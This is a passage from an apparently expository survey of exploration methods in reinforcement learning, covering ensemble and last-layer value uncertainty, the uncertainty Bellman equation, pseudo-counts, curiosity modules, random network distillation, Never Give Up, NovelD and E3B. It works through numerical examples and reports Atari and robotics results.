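Suppose B is really worth 4.5. After more tries, the heads' estimates for B might be 4.4, 4.7, 4.3 and 4.6. The mean plus one standard deviation is now 4.66, which is below A's 5.07, so the optimistic agent switches to A. An agent that samples heads also stops trying B, since B no longer has the highest value in any head. Both agents still have some uncertainty about B, but too little to affect the choice.

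The same mechanism can make an agent give up too early, as Kolter and Ng's bonus can. If B is worth 6 but all four heads estimate it near 4.5, the agent also switches to A. It returns to B only if A's estimate falls or training on other states raises B's. Classical bandit algorithms avoid this problem because their bonus, unlike the ensemble's standard deviation, contains the logarithm of the elapsed time. The bonus of a neglected action therefore grows slowly until the agent tries it again.

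Frequent rewards make the heads' estimates informative. The heads come to agree on actions the agent has tried often, while each extrapolates differently on actions it has rarely tried. Frequent rewards also give the spread a meaningful scale, because it is in the same units as the reward. B's spread of 1.52 is worth acting on because A's lead is only 0.12.

If every reward so far has been zero, resampling doesn't help, because every sample is also all zeros. The heads can then differ only because of their starting weights, and training on zeros tends to erase those differences. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, suggest that the agent may then settle on a policy too soon. Adding different noise to each head's rewards avoids this problem. Another remedy is to add a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each head.

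Chen and colleagues tested their optimistic agent on 49 Atari games, with two runs of 40 million frames per game. In 30 games, it scored higher than Double DQN, bootstrapped DQN and an agent that took a majority vote of its heads. The voting agent also beat bootstrapped DQN in most games, so part of the gain came from combining the heads' estimates and not from exploration. The optimistic and voting agents each scored highest in two of the five games with sparse rewards, so optimism gave no visible advantage there, though five games are too few to be conclusive. SUNRISE, which *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) describes as an extension of this method, also uses the ensemble's uncertainty to weight its training data.

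### Optimism with continuous actions

A robot's actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque at each joint, so an agent can't compare them all. Actor-critic methods train one network, the actor, to output a mean action and a spread, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. A second network, the critic, estimates the action's value, and training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. Soft actor-critic, a widely used method of this kind, trains two critics and learns from the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate. The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus one standard deviation.

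Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, argue that this caution harms exploration. Suppose the two critics value a familiar action at 4.8 and 5.0, and an unfamiliar one at 3 and 7. The lower estimates are 4.8 and 3, so the actor moves towards the familiar action, even though the unfamiliar one has a slightly higher mean and might be far better. Ciosek and colleagues call this pessimistic underexploration. They also point out that the actor's distribution is symmetric, so half of its random actions go back towards what earlier policies tried.

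Their optimistic actor-critic uses the lower estimate for learning and an upper estimate for exploring:

mean + β × ½ |Q₁ − Q₂|

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two critics' values. At each step, the agent finds the direction in which the upper estimate rises fastest and moves the mean of its action distribution a limited distance that way. The optimism affects only which data the agent collects, so it can't directly inflate the values it learns.

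On a simulated humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks, the method reached an average return of 5,033, compared with 4,586 for soft actor-critic, a difference larger than the margins of error. Optimism helped somewhat on a four-legged robot and hardly at all on a two-legged walker, while results for a running robot varied too much to tell. When Ciosek and colleagues replaced the upper estimate with the lower one but still shifted the actions, performance fell on the humanoid and changed little elsewhere, so the uncertainty estimate itself helped, at least on the humanoid.

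This mostly improves local search, though. The agent considers only actions close to its current policy, and because both critics learn from the same target, much of the uncertainty about later states isn't passed back to earlier ones. *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, a 2021 follow-up, removes the limit on how far the exploration policy may shift and corrects the resulting bias in training.

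### Uncertainty from a single network

In most value networks the last layer is linear. The earlier layers turn the state into a list of features φ(s), and each action's value is a weighted sum of those features. If an agent treats the features as fixed, it can apply Bayesian regression to the last layer alone. The variance of the estimated value is then proportional to

φ(s)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(s)

where the matrix M starts as the identity and grows by φφᵀ each time the agent takes that action in a state with features φ.

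This works like a visit count that generalises. Suppose states have two features, and the agent has tried an action nine times in a state with features (1, 0). The variance there has fallen from 1 to 0.1. In a state with features (0, 1) it is still 1, because the nine tries give no information about the second feature. In an unvisited state with features (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.42. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues note in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2018) that the features come from a network trained to predict reward, so they should pick up small but important details, such as the ball in the game Breakout, and ignore a change of background.

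Relying on learned features is also the weak point when rewards are sparse. Training only on zeros doesn't push a network to give a new state different features from an old one. If the new state also gets the features (1, 0), its variance is 0.1 and the agent treats it as familiar. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested a DQN with a Bayesian last layer on the deep sea problem with a 20 × 20 grid. It had the same regret as plain DQN, which the paper attributes to features learned only from unrewarded episodes.

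In 2021, Ian Osband and colleagues proposed epistemic neural networks, a more general way to express uncertainty. Such a network takes a random index z as well as the state, and variation in its output across values of z represents its uncertainty. An ensemble is the special case in which z is the number of a head. Their main example, the epinet, is a small network that takes z and the features of a conventional network and adds a correction to the conventional network's output. It can represent many hypotheses without a separate large network for each.

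The index lets the network make consistent predictions about several things at once. For example, a fair coin and a trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip. But two flips of the fair coin match only half the time, while two flips of the trick coin always match. A network can represent the trick coin by predicting heads for every flip under half of the indices and tails for every flip under the rest. An agent that keeps one index for an episode therefore acts on one hypothesis, as it does when it follows one output head.

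### Why variances add

The last-layer formula measures how much an agent has learned about one action in one state, but not how uncertain it is about what comes afterwards. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived an equation that carries uncertainty back from later states.

Start with an environment whose transitions are known and deterministic, and in which no episode visits a state twice. The agent is uncertain only about the average rewards. If it draws plausible rewards r̂ from its posterior, the action values under a fixed policy satisfy

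Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Q̂(s′, a′)

The second term depends only on rewards at later states, so if the agent's beliefs about different states are independent, the two terms are too. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². So

Var Q̂(s, a) = Var r̂(s, a) + γ² Var Q̂(s′, a′)

This has the form of a Bellman equation with variances in place of rewards.

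If the transitions are uncertain as well, the drawn value of each possible next state comes with a drawn probability P̂. Write P̄ and Q̄ for the posterior means. The error in their product splits into two parts:

P̂Q̂ − P̄Q̄ = (P̂ − P̄)Q̂ + P̄(Q̂ − Q̄)

The first part comes from not knowing the transition, and the second from not knowing the next state's value. They are uncorrelated, so their variances add. O'Donoghue and colleagues bound the first using the largest possible value, Qmax. To combine the next states, they replace the square of an average with the average of the squares, which is never smaller. The result is the uncertainty Bellman equation

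u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² Σ π(a′ | s′) P̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′)

where π is the policy and the sum runs over next states and actions. The local uncertainty ν is the variance of the reward plus a term for the transition:

ν(s, a) = Var r̂(s, a) + Q²max Σ Var P̂(s′ | s, a) / P̄(s′ | s, a)

The solution u is at least as large as the true variance of the action value.

A reward bonus of β/√n is proportional to a standard deviation, so the ordinary Bellman equation adds up standard deviations rather than variances. With 100 independent steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and no discounting, the variances of 0.01 add up to 1, so the standard deviation of the sum is also 1. Adding the standard deviations gives 10, which is ten times too large and would be correct only if the errors were perfectly correlated.

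This can distort an agent's choices. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that gives one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of H rewards, each with 1/H of the variance. After the same number of tries, the two actions' values are equally uncertain. But the summed bonuses for the chain are √H times too large, so the agent has to take the second action H times as often before the bonuses match. In a simulation with H = 10, in which the single reward was the better choice, an agent that summed bonuses took much longer to discover this than one that added variances.

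For Atari, they gave DQN a second output that learned u by temporal differences, with a Bayesian last layer supplying the local uncertainty. The agent chose the action with the largest

Q(s, a) + β ζ √u(s, a)

where ζ is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution for each action and step. They compared this with plain DQN and with a DQN that received the square root of the same local uncertainty as a reward bonus:

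| Agent | Median score, as a percentage of a human expert's | Games (of 57) above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with epsilon-greedy | 79 | 21 |
| DQN with reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, one-step updates | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150-step updates | 126 | 35 |

The reward bonus and the one-step version start from the same kind of local uncertainty, so the performance gap between them suggests that how the agent accumulates and uses that uncertainty matters. The longer updates carry uncertainty back faster and account for much of the remaining improvement. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of moves before the first reward, the 150-step version consistently scored around 3,000 points after 500 million frames with a somewhat larger β.

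That result makes it hard to separate value uncertainty strictly from novelty. The agent's local uncertainty is close to an inverse visit count in feature space, so it doesn't depend directly on the size of the rewards. The agent then propagates this novelty-like measure as value uncertainty.

Because the agent makes a fresh draw at every step, it needs exponentially many episodes to reach the chest in the deep sea, as does posterior sampling that draws a new hypothesis before every move. An optimistic agent that always adds a multiple of √u doesn't have this problem.

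Luis and colleagues also use u optimistically, but they correct its size. Suppose an action leads with a known probability of ½ to a state whose value has a variance of 4, and otherwise to a state whose value is known. The action's value includes half of the uncertain value, so its variance is a quarter of 4, or 1. The uncertainty Bellman equation multiplies the variance by ½ instead, which gives 2. Their exact version removes the excess by setting the local uncertainty to −1. In a slightly larger example from their paper, an earlier equation, already tighter than the original, overestimated the variance by 36%.

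On deep sea grids, the optimistic agent with the exact equation learned faster than agents using the earlier equation, the spread of an ensemble, or posterior sampling. Its advantage was smaller on three simulated locomotion tasks with dense rewards. On those tasks, optimism based on the raw spread of an ensemble performed worse than averaging the ensemble and ignoring its uncertainty. A value bonus therefore may not help even when rewards are dense, because overestimating the variance can cause too much exploration.

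### Turning value uncertainty into a reward

Value uncertainty can also serve as an intrinsic reward. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, argue that uncertainty about an action's value is hard to estimate directly, because the network has to generalise to futures it has never seen. They therefore wait until the agent has taken a step and compute each head's temporal-difference error for it:

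δₖ = r + γ Qₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)

where k is the number of the head and a′ is the greedy action in the next state. The intrinsic reward is β times the standard deviation of these errors across the heads.

Suppose a step earns no reward, there is no discounting, and four heads estimate the next state's value at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If their estimates for the current action are also 2, 4, 6 and 8, every error is zero and so is the intrinsic reward. The heads disagree only about what happens later, and any bonus earned there will propagate back in the usual way. If instead all four estimate the current action's value at 5, the errors are −3, −1, 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The measure therefore captures uncertainty that arises at this step or has not yet propagated back to it, much as ν separates local uncertainty from the rest.

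The agent can't use this measure to choose an action because computing it requires the reward and the next state, so it has to be a reward bonus. If the same heads learned from the bonus, uncertainty would raise the reward, and the higher reward would raise the uncertainty. Flennerhag and colleagues therefore train a second set of heads on the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, while the first set learns from extrinsic rewards alone. The agent picks a head from either set for each episode, and both sets learn from all the data. Because the bonus is a standard deviation, the second set overcounts uncertainty on long paths, but this doesn't distort the values that the first set learns.

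On deep sea grids of up to 50 × 50, this was the only method tested that performed nearly optimally in both the standard version and one with randomness. Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions solved the standard version but did much worse in the random one. Using the spread of the values, either as a reward or as a value bonus, worked less well than using the spread of the errors. Without prior functions, however, the method did not reach full performance even with a large β.

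Flennerhag and colleagues also added the method to R2D2, a large-scale descendant of DQN, and tested it on seven Atari games known to be hard to explore. The average score relative to humans rose by 30% over the baselines. In Solaris, the agent scored 14,712, compared with 3,787 for R2D2 alone and 3,282 for the novelty method random network distillation. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 5,233, above R2D2's 2,061 but below random network distillation's 10,070. It scored zero in Pitfall!, another game with very sparse rewards. The scores come from different training set-ups, so they are only roughly comparable. Flennerhag and colleagues conclude that the last two games require some exploration based on states to cover enough of the environment.

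## How does an agent measure the novelty of what it observes?

A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has observed, not on the reward it has received, so it works even before the first reward. In a small environment, the bonus can be computed from a visit count. When the observations are images, that count is almost always zero because exact images rarely repeat. In the Atari game Freeway, for example, the player may steer a chicken across a busy road a thousand times, but the cars are in different places each time, so the image at the end of nearly every crossing has a count of zero.

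Counting visits is also impractical for robots. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) considers a simulated walker whose state and action together consist of 26 numbers. Even if each number is rounded to one of ten values, a table of visit counts needs 10²⁶ entries. The agent therefore needs a measure of novelty under which a new observation can be partly familiar.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, obtain such a measure from a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen x just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model were a table in which x made up N of n screens, these would be

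ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

Bellemare and colleagues apply the same two equations to any density model and treat N and n as unknowns. The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The more familiar a screen already is, the less its probability rises after one more look. If the model is an ordinary table of counts, the formula returns the true count. For example, if x made up 2 of 100 screens, ρ is 0.02, ρ′ is 3/101 or about 0.0297, and N is 2.

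Another model might split the screen into left and right halves and multiply their frequencies. Suppose the left half of x appeared in 20 of the 100 screens and the right half in 10, but never together. Then ρ is again 0.02, but ρ′ is 21/101 × 11/101, or about 0.0226. The pseudo-count N is therefore 7.4, even though the agent has never seen this screen. If the left half had never appeared, ρ and N would both be zero.

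To test the idea on Freeway, Bellemare and colleagues made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, then walk up for 250,000, and repeat. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, even though the cars kept moving. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, where the chicken had been about 140,000 times, compared with 1,285 times at the top. Both pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so they are more useful for ranking screens by how often they have appeared than for estimating the number of appearances.

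The agent's reward bonus is

β / √(N + 0.01)

with β = 0.05. A completely new screen earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns 0.05, and the screen with the familiar halves earns 0.018.

Pseudo-counts are also related to information gain, here the amount by which an observation actually changes the model's beliefs. Define the prediction gain as ln ρ′ − ln ρ. For density models that are Bayesian mixtures of simpler models, Bellemare and colleagues prove that

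information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N

and that the prediction gain is also at most 1/√N. In the example with two halves, the prediction gain is 0.124, while 1/N is 0.135 and 1/√N is 0.37. A bonus of 1/√N therefore encourages at least as much exploration as one based on information gain. Kolter and Ng had shown that bonuses shrinking faster than 1/√n can make an agent settle on a slightly worse action, and Bellemare and colleagues conclude that immediate information gain explores too little for the same reason. The information in question is only about how often screens appear, though, and not about what the agent's actions do.

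Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. A version of DQN with this bonus learned to pass through 15 rooms consistently within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The bonus also helped A3C, an actor-critic method, reducing the number of Atari games in which it failed to beat random play by at least 50% from 15 to 10 out of 60.

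Bellemare and colleagues used a rather crude density model that learns very fast. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced it with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. But the theory requires that training on a screen never lowers that screen's probability, since the pseudo-count would otherwise be negative. The model must also learn more and more slowly, as a table does when the millionth screen changes its probabilities far less than the tenth. A network with a constant learning rate keeps changing by similar amounts, so its pseudo-counts stop growing.

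### Curiosity about the effects of actions

A density model evaluates each screen separately. An agent can instead learn to predict the effects of its actions and reward itself for prediction errors, which tend to be large in unfamiliar situations. But predicting every pixel works badly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it keeps rewarding itself for watching them, even though they don't affect it.

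Their intrinsic curiosity module makes its predictions in a space of learned features. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each screen s into a list of features φ(s).
2. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. The encoder trains together with this model, so it learns features that help to identify the action.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action and predicts the features of the next screen, φ(s′).

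The bonus is the forward model's squared error,

(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. The leaves don't help to identify the agent's action, so the encoder has no incentive to represent them. Pathak and colleagues also want the features to include things that the agent can't control but that affect it, such as a car with another driver. The inverse model gives no direct incentive for that. Nor does it remove randomness in the results of the agent's own actions, so the module is still open to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent keeps returning to something unpredictable.

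"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" reports tests of its curiosity module in a 3D maze with nine rooms, based on the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, plain A3C never found the vest, while A3C with the module learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the module succeeded in two of three runs, and a version that predicted pixels always failed. The module still solved the 270-step task when random noise filled 40% of the image. The module also sped up learning in an easier version of the task, where the agent started in random places, some of them close enough to find the vest by chance.

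In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on this bonus crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent never saw the other side, so it never received a bonus for getting there.

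VIME rewards the agent for how much its model learns, rather than for how wrong the model is. The model is a Bayesian neural network, which stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight instead of a single number. After a step, the agent works out how its beliefs about the weights would change if it trained on that step, and it adds this change to the reward:

r + η KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

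The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the belief about one weight moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the divergence is 0.17. If the belief is already narrow and moves only from 0.50 ± 0.10 to 0.51 ± 0.099, the divergence is 0.005. The bonus is the sum of these divergences over all the weights. Houthooft and colleagues replace exact updating with variational inference, which looks for the closest approximation to the posterior within a simple family, here independent normal distributions. They also divide the bonus by its typical size in recent episodes.

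On three control tasks with sparse rewards, an agent that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never reached the goal. A bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while VIME reached the goal in most runs. VIME also sped up learning on most of the tasks with dense rewards, but not on simple pole balancing, where the agent finds the best policy without a bonus. In the 270-step Doom task, VIME's average score was 46%, compared with 100% for the curiosity module. The two used different learning algorithms, so this doesn't settle which bonus is better.

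### Random network distillation

VIME is hard to run at large scale because it has to update the agent's beliefs separately for every step. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, wanted a bonus that takes only one pass through a network. They noticed that a network's errors are smaller on inputs similar to those it has trained on, almost regardless of what it has to predict. The prediction problem can therefore be arbitrary, as it is in random network distillation (RND).

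It uses two networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each observation x into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The predictor network f̂ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and its squared error is the bonus:

b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target's output for a screen is (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.4). The bonus is the squared error, 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. After training on many similar screens, the predictor's output might be (0.3, −1.1), and the bonus falls to 0.01. A screen from a new room gives a large error again.

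Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: too few similar examples, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that can't represent the answer or lacks the necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a sign of novelty. RND avoids the second because its target always gives the same output for the same input, and the third because the designer can choose a target the predictor can represent, but it can still suffer from the fourth. The error can also be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty, under assumptions that matter for the comparison with value uncertainty.

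A predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, including on screens the agent has never seen, which would make the bonus vanish too early. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell steadily as the number of examples grew, so at least in this case, ordinary training did not make the predictor generalise too far.

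#### Normalisation

The prediction error varies between games and during training, which makes it hard to choose a fixed weight for the bonus. RND therefore divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. It also normalises the observations, which matters more than usual because the target network can't adapt to their scale. If the inputs varied very little, the target's outputs would be almost the same for every screen, and the error wouldn't show which screens were new. For each pixel, RND subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays briefly before training to provide the initial estimates.

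#### Two values for two rewards

RND adds the bonus to the extrinsic reward, but the agent estimates the value of each separately. Its network has two value heads, and the total value is their sum:

V = V_E + V_I

Here V_E is the expected return from extrinsic rewards and V_I the expected return from intrinsic ones. Separating them lets the designer treat them differently. The extrinsic return stops when the game ends. Otherwise, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. The intrinsic return continues into the next game. If it stopped too, an agent about to try a dangerous jump into what may be a secret room would be too cautious, because it would treat losing as the end of all novelty when losing only means replaying the beginning. The discount factors can also differ, and a γ of 0.999 for extrinsic and 0.99 for intrinsic rewards worked well.

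When intrinsic returns continued across games, the agent found more rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, but its average score changed little. When both returns stopped at the end of each game, two value heads did slightly worse than one, contrary to what Burda and colleagues had expected. The second head is useful only because it allows the two rewards to be treated differently.

#### Results in 2018

With no extrinsic reward, one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent still earned points, because it had to pick up keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and the game awards points for both.

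Burda and colleagues then trained agents on both kinds of reward with PPO, using 128 copies of each game and 1.97 billion frames. They compared RND with PPO without a bonus and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation's random features:

| Game | PPO without a bonus | PPO with RND | PPO with next-step prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
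| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The bonus made a large difference in three of the six games and hardly any in Gravitar and Solaris. In Pitfall!, neither RND nor plain PPO found any positive reward. Flennerhag and colleagues used a higher RND score for Montezuma's Revenge in their comparison, 10,070, which comes from a larger experiment with 1,024 copies of the game.

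RND still rarely completed the first level. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for using them. RND's bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not plans that require coordinating decisions over a long time.

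### Making the error fall like a count

RND's error has no fixed relation to the number of visits. In a small test, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that the bonus differed widely between observations that the predictor had trained on equally often. The paper's method, RDD, replaces RND's target with a new random draw each time the predictor trains on an observation x. The draw comes from a normal distribution with a fixed mean μ(x) and a variance σ².

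The predictor can't match random draws, and the best it can do is output their average. After n draws, the expected squared distance between this average and the true mean is σ²/n for each output. RDD therefore uses the distance from the mean as its bonus:

b(x) = (1/d) ‖f̂(x) − μ(x)‖²

where d is the number of outputs. With σ = 1 and an ideal predictor, the expected bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.25 after four and 0.01 after a hundred. This is the 1/n rate of Kolter and Ng's bonus. A real predictor also generalises between observations and doesn't reach the ideal average, so the bonus only roughly follows the count. If σ is zero, every draw equals the mean and RDD becomes RND.

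Fang and colleagues report that RDD scored an average of 8,239 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 5,494 for RND, and 11,223 in Private Eye, compared with 3,318. In the 2018 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, RND scored much higher, at 8,152, and plain PPO scored 2,497, compared with 0 in Fang and colleagues' tests. The training conditions clearly differ, so these results support RDD's advantage over RND only within their set-up.

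### Lifelong and episodic novelty

The bonuses described so far measure lifelong novelty, which compares an observation with everything the agent has seen since training began. Once a corridor is familiar, the agent earns almost nothing for walking through it, even if the rooms behind it are still unexplored. Episodic novelty compares an observation only with those from the current episode. The agent then earns a bonus for the corridor in every episode, but only the first time it walks through.

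Never Give Up, an agent from Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combines the two. It encodes each screen with an inverse model like that of the curiosity module and stores the features in a memory that it empties at the start of each episode. The episodic bonus is

r_episodic = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

The sum runs over the most similar features in the memory, c is 0.001, and K measures similarity:

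K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

where d is the distance between the two sets of features, d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to a fairly near neighbour, and ε is 0.001. An exact match has a K of 1, and a neighbour at the typical distance has a K of about 0.001. Suppose the agent compares a screen with its ten nearest neighbours. If all ten are at the typical distance, the bonus is 9.9. If four of them are exact matches, it falls to 0.5, or 1/√4, so the sum works as a visit count for the episode.

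The agent then multiplies this by a lifelong factor:

r_intrinsic = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

where α is RND's error, rescaled so that an average error gives 1. An observation that is new over the whole of training can earn up to five times the episodic bonus. A familiar one still earns the full episodic bonus, so the agent never runs out of intrinsic reward.

The bonus would then influence the agent's behaviour forever, so Badia and colleagues train a single network to represent 32 policies with different weights β on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 pursues only extrinsic reward, but it shares what the exploring policies learn. In Pong, where rewards are dense, a version with a single exploring policy scored −9.4, while the full agent scored 19.6, close to the 20.9 of an agent without a bonus.

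They trained their agents for 35 billion frames and averaged three runs per game. The two hardest games gave opposite results:

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 without a bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 |
| R2D2 with RND | 10,400 | −0.5 |
| Episodic bonus only, one policy | 3,000 | 15,200 |
| Episodic bonus and lifelong factor, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 |
| Episodic bonus and lifelong factor, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 |

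These were the first positive scores in Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-made features. The full agent passed through 14 rooms before its first reward in that game. The improvement came from episodic novelty in Pitfall! and from lifelong novelty in Montezuma's Revenge. Badia and colleagues suggest that many rooms in Pitfall! look alike, so RND gives only a small bonus for discovering another one, and that the on-screen timer makes old rooms look new. Scores for Pitfall! varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the three versions on that game is uncertain.

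#### Rewarding the step into the unknown

A lifelong bonus can also draw an agent into one area at the expense of others. Suppose the bonus is 1/N, where N is the number of visits. Walking through a hundred states that the agent has visited a hundred times each earns as much as reaching one new state. NovelD, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NovelD*, rewards only an increase in novelty from one state to the next:

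r_intrinsic = max[ novelty(s′) − α novelty(s), 0 ] × 1{Nₑ(s′) = 1}

Nₑ is the number of visits in the current episode, and the last factor is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards. Without this factor, the agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth across the edge of the explored area. The novelty comes from RND and is measured over all of training. An earlier version, *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), uses 1/N as the novelty and α = 1. Moving between two states with a hundred visits each then earns nothing, while moving from one of them to a state on its first visit earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) points out that the agent is not penalized for returning to familiar states, because negative differences count as zero.

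Zhang and colleagues tested this on four corridors that start from the same place, with no extrinsic reward. They left out the cut-off at zero to make the comparison fair. The average numbers of visits were:

| Bonus | Corridor of 40 steps | Corridor of 10 steps | Corridor of 30 steps | Other corridor of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact visit counts | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
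| NovelD | 27,000 | 23,000 | 31,000 | 26,000 |

Agents using RND barely explored the two long corridors, while those using NovelD explored all four about equally. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, boxes and locked doors, NovelD solved the 12 hardest tasks within 120 million steps, while RND and the other methods tested earned no reward in half of them. Adding the first-visit rule to RND helped, but less than the full method did, so both parts of the formula contribute. The best α in these tests was 0.5. With that setting, an agent moving between two equally new states still earns a bonus of half the new state's novelty, so the bonus is no longer confined to the edge of the explored area.

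#### When every episode is different

Many MiniGrid tasks change layout from one episode to the next, which makes them contextual Markov decision processes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) argues that lifelong bonuses are not always appropriate for such tasks. After a thousand mazes, an agent may have seen every kind of corridor and receive hardly any lifelong bonus, even in a maze it has not yet explored.

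NovelD's first-visit rule is episodic, but it relies on exact matches. If the screen shows a running clock, every observation in the episode is different and the rule never excludes anything. E3B, from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), replaces the exact count with

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

where φ(s) are features from an inverse model and

C = λI + Σ φφᵀ

sums over the earlier states of the same episode, with I the identity matrix and λ a small constant. This has the same form as the variance from a Bayesian last layer, but the matrix starts again in every episode and the features come from predicting actions, not rewards. A state that has become familiar in one episode therefore earns its full bonus again in the next. The clock doesn't help to identify the agent's actions, so the features can leave it out.

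A designer with access to the environment's inner workings can measure episodic novelty without learned features. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains agents to trigger behaviour that has not yet appeared in the current session, and measures novelty with fixed rules based on code coverage, the parts of a program that have run so far.

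## Can value uncertainty guide an agent that has never seen a reward?

The argument behind the dense/sparse rule is that an ensemble's heads stop disagreeing if every reward so far has been zero. Suppose an agent knows one room well, has never entered the room next door, and has never received a reward. Three heads with different starting weights might value the two rooms as follows:

| | Familiar room, before training | Familiar room, after training | New room, before training | New room, after training |
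|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Head 2 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| Head 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Training pushes every estimate for the familiar room to zero. The agent has no data on the new room, but a network that has learned to output zero everywhere else may well output almost zero there too. If entering the new room carries a penalty of 0.05, all three heads now estimate a higher value for staying than for moving, so the agent stays.

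Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent that has never seen a reward needs some drive that doesn't come from its data. They demonstrate the collapse in uncertainty on a small regression problem with eleven points in a row, where every target is zero except the one on the far right. Networks that differed only in their starting weights agreed almost everywhere, even far from the data. Networks trained on different samples of the points disagreed widely beyond the right end, because some of the samples left out the non-zero target. They still agreed beyond the left end, where all the targets were zero.

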